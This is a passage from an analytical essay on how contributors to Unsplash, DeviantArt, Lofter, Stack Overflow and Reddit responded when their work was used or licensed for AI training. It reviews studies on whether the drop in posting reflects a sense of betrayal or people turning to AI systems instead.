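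Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, relied on Unsplash having chosen the 25,000 pictures almost at random from those that qualified. Its database query looked for pictures that its editors had featured and its software had confidently labelled "nature", and it stopped at 25,000 without sorting them. The researchers compared 8,298 photographers who had at least one picture in the release with 3,754 who had qualifying pictures but none in it. They tracked uploads from 18 months before the release until almost three years after.

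Relative to the comparison group, the affected photographers cut their uploads by about one picture a month, or 37 per cent. The fall was 22 per cent for photographers with one picture in the release and 45 per cent for those with several. It also grew over time, from 34 per cent in the first two years to 49 per cent after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could run on a home computer, became public. Photographers who owned professional equipment or advertised themselves as available for hire cut their uploads by more pictures than the rest.

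### How far to believe the 37 per cent

The release drew at random from qualifying pictures, so photographers with more of them were more likely to be affected. If each qualifying picture had a 50 per cent chance of inclusion, a photographer with one had a 50 per cent chance of being affected, and a photographer with five had a 97 per cent chance. The affected photographers were therefore much more active even before the release, averaging 3.44 uploads a month against 1.33 in the comparison group.

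If everyone's uploads had then halved for reasons unrelated to AI, the affected photographers would have lost 1.72 pictures a month and the others 0.67. The difference of about 1.05 is almost exactly the effect that Peukert and colleagues report. Halving is a plausible assumption, because their averages for the whole period imply that the comparison group also cut back a lot, perhaps by about half.

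As a check, the researchers ran a *Poisson regression*, which largely avoids this problem by comparing percentage changes instead of numbers of pictures. Its results are quite different.

| Comparison | Change in uploads |
|---|---|
| *Counting pictures* | |
| All affected photographers | −37% |
| One picture in the release | −22% |
| Several pictures in the release | −45% |
| *Comparing percentages* | |
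| All affected photographers | +6%, could be chance |
| Without the busiest 1% | −5%, could be chance |
| Without the busiest 5% | −16% |
| Without the busiest 10% | −18% |

Peukert and colleagues call their main result broadly robust to this check. That seems generous, since the fall disappears in the full sample. They prefer to count pictures partly because the busiest contributors matter most to a site. That is a good reason to keep those people in the sample, but it isn't evidence that they cut back.

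Photographers with a single picture in the release make for a fairer comparison. They had uploaded about 1.4 pictures a month, not far from the comparison group's rate, so a general decline would distort their result much less. Their 22 per cent fall is also fairly close to the 16 to 18 per cent in the percentage comparison. A fall of somewhat under a fifth is therefore better supported for ordinary contributors than the headline figure. The 45 per cent fall for photographers with several pictures is less reliable because they had uploaded about five a month. The professionals' larger cuts, measured in pictures, may have the same flaw.

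It is also unclear how the affected photographers knew that their own pictures were among the 25,000, which they had to know to behave differently from the comparison group. Unsplash announced the release on its blog and in a newsletter that members receive by default, but the comparison group got the same newsletter. Peukert and colleagues mention no notice to individuals. They infer that people knew because those with several pictures reacted more strongly, but a general decline could produce that result more easily than any of their others.

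The dates raise a similar doubt. The researchers start their "after" period in late June 2020, when Unsplash compiled the dataset, and describe the fall as immediate. Unsplash did not announce the release until 6 August, so any fall in July must have had another cause.

### Accounts, pictures and Instagram

Few photographers left altogether. By May 2023 about 3.8 per cent of accounts in the comparison group had been deleted, against 4.5 per cent in the affected group, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. The study's table of results shows affected photographers leaving slightly more often, but one passage in the study gives the rates the other way round.

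The pattern was reversed for pictures. Photographers had removed about 9 per cent of the pictures outside the release and only 7 per cent of those in it. Even photographers who were angry about the release would have achieved little by deleting the pictures in it, because anyone could already have copied them. Peukert and colleagues downloaded nearly the whole set on an ordinary laptop in 21 minutes.

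The researchers also found the Instagram accounts of 1,084 of the photographers. Those with pictures in the release uploaded less to Unsplash, but their posting on Instagram did not change relative to the comparison group. This suggests that they had neither given up photography nor moved their pictures to Instagram. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers could see only each person's 20 latest posts and left out anyone whose visible posts all came after the release. This excluded many frequent posters, in whom a change would have been easiest to see.

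The release may have affected the quality of the collection as well as its size. Pictures that the affected photographers uploaded afterwards were about 5 per cent more similar to the existing collection and had 14 to 29 per cent more near-duplicates in it. Most of the difference came from a change in who was still uploading, as individual photographers mostly kept taking the same kinds of picture. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from a co-author's university, gives smaller effects across the platform, with 4 per cent less variety and 2.5 per cent more repetition.

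### Releasing the whole catalogue

Peukert and colleagues also estimate what would have happened if Unsplash had released every picture for commercial AI. They write in their introduction that the supply of new pictures would have fallen by half, but they calculate a fall of 39 per cent. They get this figure by applying the estimated fall among affected photographers, about 40 per cent, to all contributors. The 2020 release covered only about 4 per cent of contributors, so it reduced the total supply by less than 2 per cent.

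The researchers convert the 39 per cent fall into 386,264 missing pictures, which is too few. Unsplash's stock grew by about 3 million pictures over the three years, and 39 per cent of that is nearly 1.2 million. The researchers multiplied the number of pictures in 2020 by the change in pictures per contributor, which leaves out the growth in contributors from about 199,000 to 339,000. If the true fall is nearer 16 to 22 per cent, the loss would be roughly 500,000 to 670,000 pictures.

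Even these corrected totals are based on the assumption that every contributor would react like nature photographers whose work the editors had featured. People who post a holiday photo once a year might not notice. But a full release would probably get more attention, and contributors might cut back because they saw others do so, as the Zurich students did.

### Unpaid writers at the Huffington Post

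AOL bought the Huffington Post for $315 million in February 2011, and the site's unpaid writers received none of the money. The sale had nothing to do with AI. Lee tracked 2,837 of the writers from six months before the sale until six months after. Their output was steady before the sale. Compared with the start of the period, they published 11.7 per cent fewer articles in the first month after the sale, 36.7 per cent fewer in the second, and 39 per cent fewer in the fifth. Writers whose biographies identified them as journalists cut back more than the others.

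Lee had no comparison group, because the sale affected every writer at once. Lee also included only people who had published something before February 2011, which could produce a decline even if nobody minded the sale. Suppose that 8 per cent of writers left every month and an equal number of newcomers replaced them. Before the sale, the newcomers would count towards the total, which would stay level. After the sale they would not count, so the total would fall by 8 per cent in the first month, 15 per cent by the second and 34 per cent by the fifth.

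Such turnover probably explains part of the fall, but it would have caused a gradual decline. Instead, the fall tripled between the first month and the second and then barely changed, which looks more like a reaction. Some writers went on strike, and a group sued AOL and the Huffington Post, though the court dismissed the case. The new owners may also have accepted fewer unpaid articles, and article counts alone don't show whether the owners accepted fewer or writers submitted fewer.

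If much of the fall was a reaction to the sale, self-protection does not easily explain it. Many of the writers, especially the journalists, wrote to build an audience, which the sale did not take away, and nobody was training a machine to replace them. They had lost little, but they had watched the owners collect a large sum for a site they had helped build. Homans thought people make this kind of comparison, between their own return and other people's, when they judge whether an exchange is just. The journalists also had a professional reason to object, since colleagues' free articles can make it harder for them to charge for their own.

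### DeviantArt's image generator

DeviantArt, one of the oldest and largest sites for sharing art, launched an AI image generator called DreamUp on 11 November 2022. Every work on the site became available for training AI unless the artist opted out. After two days of protest, DeviantArt excluded works from AI training unless artists agreed. Some artists had already closed their accounts or stopped posting. In January 2023 artists brought a class action against DeviantArt and two AI companies.

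*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists on DeviantArt with 559 craft artists, leaving out anyone who used AI. The digital artists make pictures of things like dragons and sea monsters, which an image generator can imitate easily. The craft artists post photographs of handmade jewellery, dolls and woodwork. After the launch, the digital artists published 21 per cent fewer works relative to the craft artists.

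That figure comes from a method that compares percentages. Ordinary regression gives a fall of 12 per cent, which chance could explain. The two groups had posted at fairly similar rates, so the Unsplash problem is milder here. However, the craft group is small, and a few of its members post very large amounts. When Lin limited the influence of extreme accounts, the estimates ranged from 10 to 19 per cent. All these estimates may be slightly low, because the data leave out artists who had closed their accounts before Lin collected them.

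The comparison also misses any anger that both groups shared. DeviantArt included the craft artists' photographs by default too. If they resented this as much as the digital artists did, and posted less because of it, the comparison cancels out that shared reaction. The 21 per cent therefore measures only the extra reaction of artists whose work AI can imitate more easily, which could well be self-protection.

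Other image generators, including Stable Diffusion, had come out in the four months before DreamUp, so digital artists may have been reacting to AI in general. Lin tests this with 1,467 artists who also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. The digital artists among them cut their output on DeviantArt by 24 per cent relative to the craft artists, while their output on Instagram fell by only 6 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. If AI had led them to make less art, they should have posted less on both sites. They seem to have kept making art but stopped showing some of it on DeviantArt.

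They don't appear to have held back because they were losing viewers either. Lin found no significant drop in views or downloads per work relative to the craft artists. The better-known artists also didn't withdraw more than the others.

Total uploads to a site can rise even while most of its artists post less. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) sampled 250 artists with more than 2,000 followers and found that uploads rose on DeviantArt between January 2021 and October 2023 but fell on its competitor ArtStation. The paper did not separate artists who used AI from those who did not. Lin found that about 11 per cent of artists had adopted AI and that the established ones among them published at least 55 per cent more. A developer looking for new human-made work could therefore find less of it than a site's total suggests.

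### Lofter, where the generator lasted two days

Lofter, a Chinese site for art, writing and photography, launched an AI tool for making profile pictures in March 2023. It said the tool had been trained on open-source data, not on its members' work. Members objected anyway, and Lofter withdrew the tool within two days. Two weeks before the launch, another Chinese art site, Graffiti Kingdom, had banned AI-generated images.

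Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose studied both decisions in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*. They compared artists with others who had joined the same site some months earlier, at the same stage of membership. Activity fell on Lofter and rose on Graffiti Kingdom. Lin cites an earlier version of the study, which put the fall on Lofter at 40 to 50 per cent and found that it lasted after the tool was gone. Popular artists, artists who disliked AI and artists who also posted on other sites cut back the most. The larger cutback among artists who also posted elsewhere fits Emerson's view that people with alternatives leave first.

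The researchers conclude that artists were responding more to what they inferred from the decisions about their future on each site than to the tool itself. In NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting*, they say that such a choice "signals to people how much their own skills and contributions will be valued". Lofter's quick withdrawal of the tool supports this reading, because artists no longer had to compete with it. But artists may have expected Lofter to try again, or may have been responding to the image generators that were spreading that spring. The ban is harder to interpret, because it gave artists a welcome signal and also removed competing images. In an earlier version of the study, Peukert and colleagues describe the ban's effects as mixed, with less activity among artists who worried about copyright.

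### Lost trust or self-protection

In the formula for uploading, Joan may stop uploading because she trusts the company less, or because the harm, her return or her alternatives have changed. Upload records do not show which of these reasons applies. Esade confirms that nobody asked the Unsplash photographers why they had cut back.

Much of the Unsplash evidence suggests that photographers were protecting themselves. Unsplash broke no term of its licence, since photographers had already agreed that anyone could use their pictures commercially. A photographer who had accepted that a company might print her picture on a calendar without paying could still feel that giving 25,000 pictures to AI developers was different, and a contract theorist would agree with her. But Unsplash did nothing new to its photographers in August 2022, when the measured fall grew. The change was that AI could now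 produce convincing pictures, and people knew it.

The affected photographers were also three times as likely as the others to join Unsplash+, a paid service that started in October 2022 and forbids AI training. Those who joined seem to have still expected Unsplash to keep its word and wanted better terms. The comparison is rough, though, because the affected photographers had been busier from the start, and busy photographers are probably more eager to be paid.

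The clearest evidence that artists may post less for economic reasons comes from Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrations and comics. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* reports that illustrators there who did not rely on AI uploaded less after a prominent image generator launched. Comic artists, whose pictures have to match from one panel to the next, were less affected. Illustrations also attracted fewer bookmarks, and illustrators cut back most when they drew characters from series with a large influx of AI images, such as Pokémon. Artists facing that competition have a reason to post less even if they trust the site.

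DeviantArt is harder to explain in this way. Its digital artists had not lost viewers, but they posted less on the site after it enrolled them without asking, while posting about as much as before on Instagram. The site reversed its default after two days, so artists who believed it no longer had to withhold work to keep DeviantArt from training on it. They kept posting less, which suggests that some had lost trust in the site and didn't believe its new promise. Others may have feared that AI companies would copy the site whatever its settings were.

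An artist may have both motives for keeping her drawings to herself. She may want to protect her income and think that the site has shown it will not do so for her. The difference between the motives matters to the site because an artist who has lost trust might come back if it made a promise she believed, while one who fears cheap imitation would want to know how the promise would stop anyone from copying her work.

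Joan earns nothing from birdsong, so the evidence about contributors who could lose income may not apply to her. The Unsplash contributors most like her, those without professional equipment, also uploaded about 0.7 fewer pictures a month than the comparison group, although a general decline among busy contributors may have inflated this figure too. Fear for their income is unlikely to be the reason for most of them. They may have felt used, or they may have seen less point in posting pictures that a computer could now make.

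## Stack Overflow's AI deals and two explanations of its decline

Many of the artists who withdrew from DeviantArt could lose income to an image generator. Programmers who answer questions on Stack Overflow are more like Joan, since nobody pays them for their answers, though a good record on the site can help them find a job. When the company licensed their answers to AI developers in 2024, some of them deleted or defaced what they had written. The site now receives fewer than 1,000 new questions a month, and some people blame the decline on the company's betrayal of its members. But programmers can also ask an AI system their questions, so the site might have declined even without a deal. This rival explanation is *substitution*, in which people contribute less because an AI system now meets the need the platform used to meet.

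### The ban and the strike

Members of Stack Overflow vote on one another's questions and answers. Votes earn authors reputation points, which bring privileges such as commenting (50 points) and downvoting (125). Elected volunteers moderate the site, and members use a discussion site called Meta to argue about how the company runs Stack Overflow.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its answers read well but were often wrong, and Stack Overflow banned them within a week. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ban received 5,249 more votes for than against, the highest score ever on Meta.

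On 30 May 2023 Stack Overflow told moderators to apply a "very strict standard of evidence" before suspending anyone for posting AI answers. According to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), the company said that moderators' intuition was inadequate and that software for detecting AI text was demonstrably inaccurate. These were serious reasons, because a programmer with a stiff prose style could lose an account over a wrong guess. The moderators replied that the new standard made it practically impossible to keep AI answers out. A volunteer may need half an hour to find the mistake in a plausible answer that a member generated in seconds.

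In June, moderators went on strike. The 125 who signed the strike letter stopped closing unsuitable questions and handling posts that members had reported. Scholtz and colleagues found that the number of questions closed dipped, and one moderator posted a picture of the growing backlog. According to *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025), a study of the strike, the strikers also opposed new limits on the API, through which other programs request posts, and on the data dump, a regular public download of the whole archive. The strike ended on 2 August 2023.

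Some of the resentment was older than ChatGPT. In *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter*, jlericson (2023), a former contributor, traced it to 2019, when the company removed a volunteer moderator and an employee then discussed the case with a reporter. He thought the company had fallen short of its obligations to volunteers, whose work was valuable whether or not anyone could make money from it. Long-standing members had heard such complaints before, so they may have been especially quick to see the next decision as another breach, like the managers in Robinson and Morrison's survey whose earlier employers had broken promises.

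### The partnerships and the defaced answers

In April 2023, before the strike, the chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, had written that AI models were powerful because they had learned from sites such as Stack Overflow. He said the company wanted to build models that would reward contributors. In 2024 Stack Overflow announced partnerships with Google and, in May, with OpenAI. OpenAI would pay to subscribe to OverflowAPI, a service that gives continuous access to the public posts, and could train its models on them. ChatGPT would also show answers from the site and credit them, and Stack Overflow would use OpenAI's models to improve its own products.

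In its press release, Stack Overflow presented the deal as a way to give AI tools vetted, accurate data and to reinvest in features for its community. But when Stack Overflow (2024) announced the deal on Meta, its staff said that the work had barely begun and that they did not want to mislead anyone with specific promises. A reply asking the company to address members' most obvious concerns in the post itself received 309 votes. The staff's caution was honest, but it meant that members learned of the deal before the company could say how it would affect them.

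Some members tried to remove their answers but could not delete the posts, so they edited them instead, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. One member cut 1,192 characters from a post and another replaced the text with a string of the letter h. Others changed their usernames to say that they no longer fed AI. Ben, a designer at Epic Games, replaced his highest-rated answers with a protest message. TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal* reports that the original text was back within an hour and his account was suspended for seven days. Moderators across the site reversed an unusually large number of edits around the time of the announcement.

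The protesters argued that nobody had asked for their consent. The site offered no way to opt out of AI training, so editing their posts was the closest they could come to refusing. Some also cited the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law. That right covers personal data, so it might require the company to remove a member's name, but it applies much less clearly to an answer about how to sort a list.

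One user received an email that justified reversing the edits by saying that a post becomes part of the "collective efforts" of everyone who has contributed to it. ITPro could not confirm that Stack Overflow sent the email, but the site's terms also say that contributors cannot revoke their permission. The argument has some merit, because other members may have corrected, commented on and linked to an answer, and somebody with the same problem may need it years later. Moderators who had gone on strike to keep bad AI answers off the site had a similar reason to remove protest messages from good answers.

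### An open licence and its two conditions

Every post on Stack Overflow carries a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA, in version 2.5, 3.0 or 4.0 depending on when the member wrote it. Anyone may copy, adapt and even sell a post if they credit the author. If they publish an adapted version, they must release it under the same licence so that others can reuse it too, a condition called *share-alike*.

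These conditions are hard to apply to a language model. A chatbot that looks up a post while answering a question can link to it, and OpenAI promised credit of roughly this kind. But a model usually cannot trace an answer to any one of the millions of posts it was trained on, so there is no particular author to credit. Companies such as OpenAI also do not release their leading models under a share-alike licence. Some commenters studied by Scholtz and colleagues felt that AI companies were evading the spirit of the licence. Others complained that credit would appear only in legal footnotes or technical documentation, where nobody reading an answer would see it.

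It is still unclear whether anyone broke the licence, because Creative Commons doubts that the licence's conditions bind AI developers in many cases. The site's terms also allow the company to publish members' posts and let others use them.

Other contributors thought open reuse was the whole point of the site. The strikers who opposed limits on the API and the data dump in 2023 wanted the archive to be easier to copy. Their position implies that a company wrongs contributors when it restricts access to their posts, whoever uses them. Someone with this view could see the OpenAI deal as fairly harmless, because the posts stayed public and the licence had always allowed commercial use. The same person might object strongly if the company restricted the free download to protect sales of the paid service.

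People who value openness can also object to the deal because of share-alike, which makes generalised exchange a legal condition. Anyone may use the common pool if they share their improvements. An AI company that keeps its model private takes from the pool without adding to it, and people's conversations with the model are private too. Members who believed in open reuse could therefore disagree about the deal, depending on whether they cared more that anyone could use the posts or that everyone who used them gave something back.

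### Five complaints

Scholtz and colleagues used netnography, or fieldwork in an online community, to follow discussions on the site from April 2023 to July 2025. They concentrated on reactions to four official posts and collected 328 comments and related posts. They then closely analysed the 81 written by members with more than 1,000 reputation points, who make up about 9 per cent of active users. They sorted the complaints into themes, labelled each reaction positive, negative or neutral, and checked the labels with language-processing software.

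Members voted against all four official posts. The OpenAI announcement had a net score of −1,065, the Google announcement −459, a post on integrating ChatGPT −216 and one on the 2025 developer survey −131. But the OpenAI post had by far the most views, at 56,117. Per 100 views, the net scores were about −1.9 for OpenAI, −1.8 for Google, −0.9 for the ChatGPT integration and −1.0 for the survey. Members seem to have disliked the two partnerships about equally, and roughly twice as much as the other two initiatives.

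The table gives the five themes, with the expectation that each one mainly concerns.

| Complaint | What commenters objected to | Negative reactions | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Credit that was missing or that readers would never see | 98% | Reliability |
| Compensation | The company sold members' work and kept the money | 99% | Fairness in sharing gains |
| Autonomy | Nobody asked members or let them refuse | 84% | Fairness in making decisions |
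| Trust | Talk of "socially responsible AI" seemed hollow | All | Reliability |
| Representation | Decisions ignored members, and survey questions seemed slanted towards AI | Nearly all or all | Fairness in making decisions |

Each percentage is the share of reactions on a theme that were negative, after the researchers had left out neutral ones. The percentages do not measure how many members had the complaint, so the 99 per cent for compensation does not mean that nearly everyone wanted to be paid.

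The table has no row for mutual benefit, but the subject comes up throughout the comments. One member asked what members would get for curating a huge corporation's data, apart from a product they would have to pay for (net score 314). Scholtz and colleagues placed this comment under attribution, although it is about what members get in return, not credit. Another member wrote "I feel violated, cheated upon, betrayed, and exploited" (net score 460), which is close to a definition of violation in Morrison and Robinson's sense. Autonomy drew the most disagreement, perhaps because some members thought that the licence had already given permission.

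The comments support both theories. Commenters who wanted a share of the fee were complaining about the exchange, and those who wanted a veto were complaining that the company had no right to decide alone. Many made both complaints.

The sample consists of engaged, experienced members who reacted to four posts. People who did not mind the deals had less reason to comment, and those who had already left were no longer there to do so. The commenters matter out of proportion to their numbers, because people like them wrote and curated much of what the AI companies wanted. But Scholtz and colleagues did not track whether the angry members later answered fewer questions, and they say they cannot tell from their study what caused the decline.

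### The evidence for substitution

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with those on four similar sites between January 2019 and early June 2023. Two of these sites were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese programming site, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Relative to these sites, activity on Stack Overflow fell by an average of about 16 per cent after ChatGPT appeared, and by about 25 per cent by the end of April 2023. The study compared percentage changes, so its result avoids the main flaw in the headline figure for Unsplash.

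The fall in posting was largest for the most widely used programming languages, such as Python and JavaScript, because ChatGPT had seen the most examples of them. Posts received about as many votes as before, so the missing ones were not simply the worst. Some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which would make the estimate slightly too small. The estimate for questions alone, about 12 per cent, is less certain because it is not statistically significant at the usual level.

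Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen compared Stack Overflow with groups for programmers on the discussion site Reddit. An early version of the study, presented in *Generative AI and UGC* (Burtch, 2023), covered October 2022 to March 2023 and compared those months with the same period a year earlier. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published study found a fall of 12 per cent in daily visits to Stack Overflow and more than 10 per cent in questions. Activity in the Reddit groups did not decline. According to Boston University's *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2025), the researchers think that social ties protected the Reddit groups. A programmer can get a working line of code from ChatGPT, but one who wants to complain about a new framework probably wants other programmers to listen.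 Reddit later made its own licensing deals.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a third study, in which Sharma and Li analysed about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 per cent, or about 10,700 a month, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 per cent, or about 1,700 a month. Substitution explains this pattern well, because models are best at answering questions that people have often asked before. People angry with the company would have little reason to stop asking only the common questions.

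### From 109,000 questions a month to 969

The number of questions on Stack Overflow had been falling for years before ChatGPT. It peaked at about 207,000 in March 2014, and yearly totals fell from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022. Many people blame the site's treatment of newcomers. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49 per cent of which met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. The yearly totals in this table also come from PPC Land.

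| Year | New questions | Change from previous year | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | | ChatGPT released on 30 November |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% | Moderators' strike |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% | Google and OpenAI partnerships |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% | |
| 2026, to July | 12,322 | | |

Monthly question counts vary with the date of the query. Pang and colleagues give 108,563 questions for November 2022 and 25,566 for December 2024, a fall of 76 per cent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, used a later query and found 109,120 and 17,915. The public database leaves out deleted questions, so a month's total can shrink as moderators and authors delete more of them. Some recent months, however, have larger totals in the later query than in earlier ones. Both counts show a steep fall, and Cornelißen found only 969 new questions in September 2026,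 less than 1 per cent of the number in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

The yearly decline steepened after the partnerships, possibly because many members left in anger. But AI tools also improved greatly in those years, and programmers began to use them inside their code editors, which could also explain the steeper decline.

The company accepts that habits have changed. In an October 2026 blog post, which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces, its head of community reported that 64 per cent of respondents to its survey visited less often for simple questions. The head of community added that programmers reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers, and that the site's content still helped to train AI models. The survey results fit Sharma and Li's findings, though people who answer a company's survey are probably more attached to it than people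 who have left.

### Askers and answerers

The well-known graph of Stack Overflow's decline counts questions, which are a poor measure of whether contributors felt betrayed. People ask because they need help, and someone who resents the company may still ask if nothing else works. Answering is closer to a gift, so if feeling betrayed made people less cooperative, the drop should appear first among those who wrote answers, especially those who wrote many.

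Answers fell faster than questions in some of the data. Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions*, counted 543,533 answers before ChatGPT's release and 425,391 afterwards, a fall of 22 per cent. Questions with an accepted answer, one that the asker had marked as solving the problem, fell by 26 per cent. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated a larger fall for all posts than for questions alone.

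Several things other than contributors feeling betrayed could explain these declines. Later questions had less time to attract answers before researchers counted them. If ChatGPT took the easy questions, the remaining ones were harder to answer. Moderators also deleted AI answers under the ban. The declines began before the company had licensed anything to OpenAI.

The evidence on who left is mixed. Ghimire and Gupta (2026), in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow*, note that Burtch and colleagues found the decline mostly among newer users, while experienced contributors stayed. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months. Newer members tended to leave first, but from 2022 high-reputation members left at a rising rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).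 The two findings are compatible if experts were slower to leave, as one would expect of people with more standing to lose.

Ching offers a third explanation. When anyone can produce an expert-looking answer in seconds, real expertise stops standing out, and experts feel that other people no longer value their effort. In terms of social exchange, experts get less in return even though the company has broken no promise. In the formula for uploading, substitution raises the value of an asker's best alternative, Ching's effect lowers the expert's return or enjoyment, and betrayal lowers the trust that the company will use the work as agreed. These effects cannot be distinguished by counting posts. The News International suggests that Ching's figures show AI, rather than the site's strict moderation, to be the main cause, but records of who left cannot establish that without a comparison group.

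### What could separate betrayal from substitution

Stack Overflow's AI partnerships came too late to explain much of its decline. The 25 per cent fall that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured came before the strike and about a year before the OpenAI partnership, so neither can have caused it. The long decline before ChatGPT also came before the partnerships. In 2023, before the company announced either partnership, the site received about 548,000 fewer questions than in 2022, which is some 45 per cent of the whole fall between 2022 and 2025. Earlier distrust may have contributed to these losses, since the quarrel of 2019 came before them.

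Substitution also explains only part of what happened. It accounts for programmers who stopped posting, but not for those who replaced good answers with gibberish or for the 125 moderators who stopped work together. Those people were reacting to what the company had done. It is still unclear how much the deals added to a decline that was already under way, and three kinds of data would help measure their effect.

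Researchers could match each member who protested in May 2024 with one who did not protest but had answered about as often on the same topics, then compare the share of available questions each went on to answer. They would need to compare shares because everyone would answer fewer questions on an emptier site. A sudden gap after the announcement would suggest that protesters felt betrayed, while substitution and Ching's effect should affect both groups, and more gradually. Members who had already lost interest may be more likely to protest, so the researchers would have to check that the protesters' answers were not already falling faster before the announcement.

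Researchers could also compare topics. Substitution should reduce posts most on topics where AI gives good answers, as it did in 2023. An angry contributor who knows an obscure language has as much reason to stop as one who knows Python. If answers to questions about obscure languages had also fallen sharply in the weeks after the OpenAI announcement, substitution would be a poor explanation. This comparison gets harder each year as AI systems become competent in more obscure languages.

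Finally, they could look at what the same people did elsewhere, as Lin did with DeviantArt artists on Instagram. If a member stopped answering on Stack Overflow but kept helping strangers on Reddit or the code-sharing site GitHub, they still wanted to help, which would count against the idea that AI had made human answers seem pointless. The member might also have been drawn by Reddit's more active community, so the evidence would be stronger if they had moved within days of the announcement.

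## Why many contributors stay after a breach

Seven in eight customers of 23andMe left their genetic data with the company when it put the data up for sale. Social exchange theory and social contract theory predict that people who feel wronged will withdraw, yet many who object go on contributing. Contributors who stay may not know what the platform has done, or they may have stayed because of a default setting. They may have too much to lose by leaving, or they may not mind. Reddit, a discussion site, provides some evidence on each possibility, because its members protested in 2023, the company has sold their posts to AI developers since 2024, and researchers can count what members write.

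### The protest over paid access

Reddit is made up of communities called subreddits, each on one topic and run by volunteer moderators. For years its API was free, and independent developers used it to build phone apps for reading and posting. In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users of the API $0.24 per 1,000 requests. Its chief executive said the main reason was that AI developers had been training language models on Reddit's comments without paying. The charge made the independent apps too expensive to run, and six of them closed on 1 July.

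From 12 June, moderators protested by making their subreddits private. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), which describes an experiment running on Reddit that month, puts the number of private subreddits at almost 7,000. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, put it at over 8,000 and describe the protest as one against Reddit's dealings with AI companies. That description is slightly misleading, because the moderators wanted access to stay free, as the Stack Overflow strikers did. The moderators objected to Reddit shutting other developers out, whereas Joan objects to her company letting an AI firm in.

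Reddit did not give way to the protest. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) identified 9,125 people who posted in the apps' subreddits during 2023 and followed their activity across the site. The table gives daily averages of their activity for the four months before the protest and the four months after the apps closed.

| Daily average | February–May | August–November | Change |
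|---|---|---|---|
| Active app users | 3,263 | 2,548 | −22% |
| Comments by app users | 17,404 | 14,610 | −16% |
| Active app users who had threatened to leave | 75 | 41 | −45% |
| All active users in ten popular subreddits | 127,200 | 126,725 | −0.4%, could be chance |

Waltenberger and colleagues write that 22 per cent of the app users left for good. But daily numbers also fall when people comment less often, such as every other day instead of every day. The dates of people's final comments are better evidence of departures. On 30 June, the apps' last day, 331 people wrote their final comment, compared with about six on an ordinary day. Another 4 per cent of the group stopped within the next fortnight, bringing the total to roughly 8 per cent. Ordinary turnover may explain some of the remaining fall. At six people a day, about 1,100 of the group, or 12 per cent, would have stopped over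 six months anyway.

The steady numbers in the ten popular subreddits show only that there was no mass exodus. The apps had perhaps 1.8 million daily users, about 2.5 per cent of Reddit's 73 million. If 22 per cent of those app users had left, Reddit would have lost about 0.5 per cent of its daily users, far less than the ordinary day-to-day variation. Four of the ten subreddits were also about sport, where activity depends on the season.

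### The licensing deals and what happened to posting

By early 2024 Reddit had sold AI developers access to its posts in contracts worth more than $200 million over about three years. AdExchanger reports that a deal with Google was worth $60 million and that Reddit has another with OpenAI. Licensing still brings in much less than advertising. In the third quarter of 2026 Reddit took in $847 million from advertising and $48 million from everything else, including licensing fees (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). But investors care about the deals. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports that the company's shares fell 21 per cent after it announced no new ones.

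The number of people using Reddit each day kept rising, from 116 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Reddit, 2025) to 130.3 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*. The total then stalled, and Reddit warned that it might drop by more than a tenth by the end of the year because search engines were sending fewer people. But these figures include people who read Reddit and never post, so they are weak evidence of whether contributors withdrew.

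Comments are a better measure, but they too can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to trust. In August 2024 Google extended its AI summaries, which appear above ordinary search results and link to their sources, to six more countries. Google bars sexually explicit subreddits from these summaries, so Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) used those subreddits as a comparison group in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*. They followed 105,012 subreddits from January 2024 to July 2025. Relative to the explicit subreddits, daily comments in the others rose by 12.0 per cent and the number of people commenting by 12.4 per cent. There was no clear change in the number of new threads. The gains were largest in subreddits where people shared opinions and experiences, but mostly disappeared there once Google let searchers ask its AI follow-up questions.

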